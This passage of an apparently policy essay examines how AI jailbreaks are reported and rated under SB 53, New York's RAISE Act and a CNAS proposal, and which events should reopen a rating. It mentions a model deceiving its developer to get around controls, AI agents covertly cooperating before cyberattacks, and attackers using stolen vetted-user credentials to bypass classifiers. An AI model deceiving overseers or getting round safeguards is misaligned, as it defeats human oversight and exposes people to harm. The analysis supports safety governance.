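- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

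A gap that another safeguard covered fits none of these. Even a universal jailbreak wouldn't have to be reported until someone had used it to cause catastrophic harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under the version that legislators passed in 2025, a critical failure of technical controls would have been reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak might have qualified, but if another safeguard covered the gap, the developer could have argued that the risk had not increased. Later amendments brought New York's definition close to California's, so a covered gap is unlikely to be reportable in New York either.

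Another part of SB 53, which may be more relevant, forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might have trouble relying on that exception if it publicly claimed that its other safeguards covered a gap but had never tested them on it.

#### Government action

CNAS wants the US government to match its response to a jailbreak's severity. Responses would range from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. To support these decisions, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and its variants, trying it on other companies' models, rating it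 and deciding what to disclose. They would also meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

The rating would have four criteria: how many subjects the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people can obtain the technique, and whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or extended work by an AI agent, which CNAS calls depth. None of these directly measures how well other safeguards cover the gap, but offline monitoring could somewhat lower the depth rating, while it doesn't lower ratings on Anthropic's scale. If reviewers reliably closed an attacker's account within a day, a jailbreak that could otherwise support a week-long attack would have less depth.

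Officials could reproduce the jailbreak on the complete product to see how much gets through without relying on the developer's figures. They would need the developer's cooperation to learn how much would get through with one safeguard removed. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to materially more capable models, which would at least give them more time to test.

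Government raters can be as secretive as companies. The administration never published its June order on Fable 5. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House also decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities. If officials rated jailbreaks against unpublished criteria, developers would have the same complaint about officials that researchers now have about developers.

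### Events that should reopen a rating

A rating based on coverage describes how particular safeguards performed when they were tested. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience, but its draft severity scale doesn't list events that would require a new assessment. The following list would cover most of the ways coverage can go out of date.

| Event | What may change | What to check |
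|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains, loosens or removes the covering safeguard | Conditional miss rate | Run the gap's test requests again |
| The model becomes available through a new product or access route | Share of traffic that the safeguard checks | Send the requests through the new route |
| A more capable model uses the same safeguards | Harm per answer | Have experts grade the new answers |
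| Someone publishes the technique | Number of attackers, and how many tries they need | Repeat the test with the published version |
| Someone finds a new gap in the covering safeguard | Whether one request can use both gaps | Test the two techniques together |

Retraining can do damage that the usual statistics don't show. Suppose the developer retrains the invented output classifier and its misses fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 requests, while its misses within the reported gap rise from 20 to 25. The classifier is better overall, but 25% more harmful answers get through.

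New access routes include ones that the developer never intended to open. In 2025, Anthropic let some users it had vetted by hand use models without the classifiers' restrictions. If an attacker obtained one of those users' credentials, the classifiers would provide no coverage on that route. That year, Anthropic also paid outside companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, which can reveal both this kind of access and the publication of a technique.

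A more capable model can raise the rating even if every classifier performs as before. If each answer is five times as harmful, the gap moves up a full level on the fivefold scale. OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, after its Astra model approached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That overhead gives the company a reason to trim the monitoring later, and any rating that relied on it would then need review.

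#### Existing rules for updates

Some rules for whole models come close to listing what should trigger a revision. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template for company safety frameworks that requires a reassessment at least once a year or upon material changes. The template draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though METR doesn't consider it state of the art. The code asks developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. They have to update that case if, for example, the model's abilities or uses change materially. The same approach would work for a single gap.

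A yearly review alone would be much too slow. If each of the five events in the table has a 5% chance of happening in any month, independently of the others, the chance that none of them happens is 77% over one month, 21% over six months and 5% over a year.

CVSS users are supposed to update the Threat metric as they learn about exploits and attacks. If they don't, the score can be too low. The invented gap, for example, would stay at 6.6 instead of rising to 8.7 after attackers got hold of the technique. Credit for coverage has the same weakness, since a developer has to enter it and then remember to withdraw it.

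Nuclear ratings change mainly when investigators learn more about what happened. The INES manual allows officials to give a provisional rating and revise it later. Japan's regulator first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident Level 4, then Level 5, and within about a month Level 7. In the United States, the NRC itself assigns each finding a colour for its severity. If the finding may rate above Green, the lowest level, the operator can respond before the NRC decides and appeal afterwards. Outside researchers have no comparable right to respond or appeal when a developer rates a jailbreak they found.

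Neither nuclear system reopens an old rating because a plant later changes its equipment. US rules require the operator to evaluate a proposed change before making it, and to get the NRC's approval if the change would more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in important safety equipment. The equivalent for AI developers would be to redo the ratings that depend on a classifier before releasing a changed version of it.

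Retesting would take little work, since a developer with 200 open gaps and 50 stored requests for each would have to run only 10,000 requests. Motivation is the harder problem, because a developer has more reason to reopen a rating that might fall than one that might rise. It would help if, by default, any event on the list returned the gap to the rating it would have if no other safeguard covered it, until the developer had finished the new tests.
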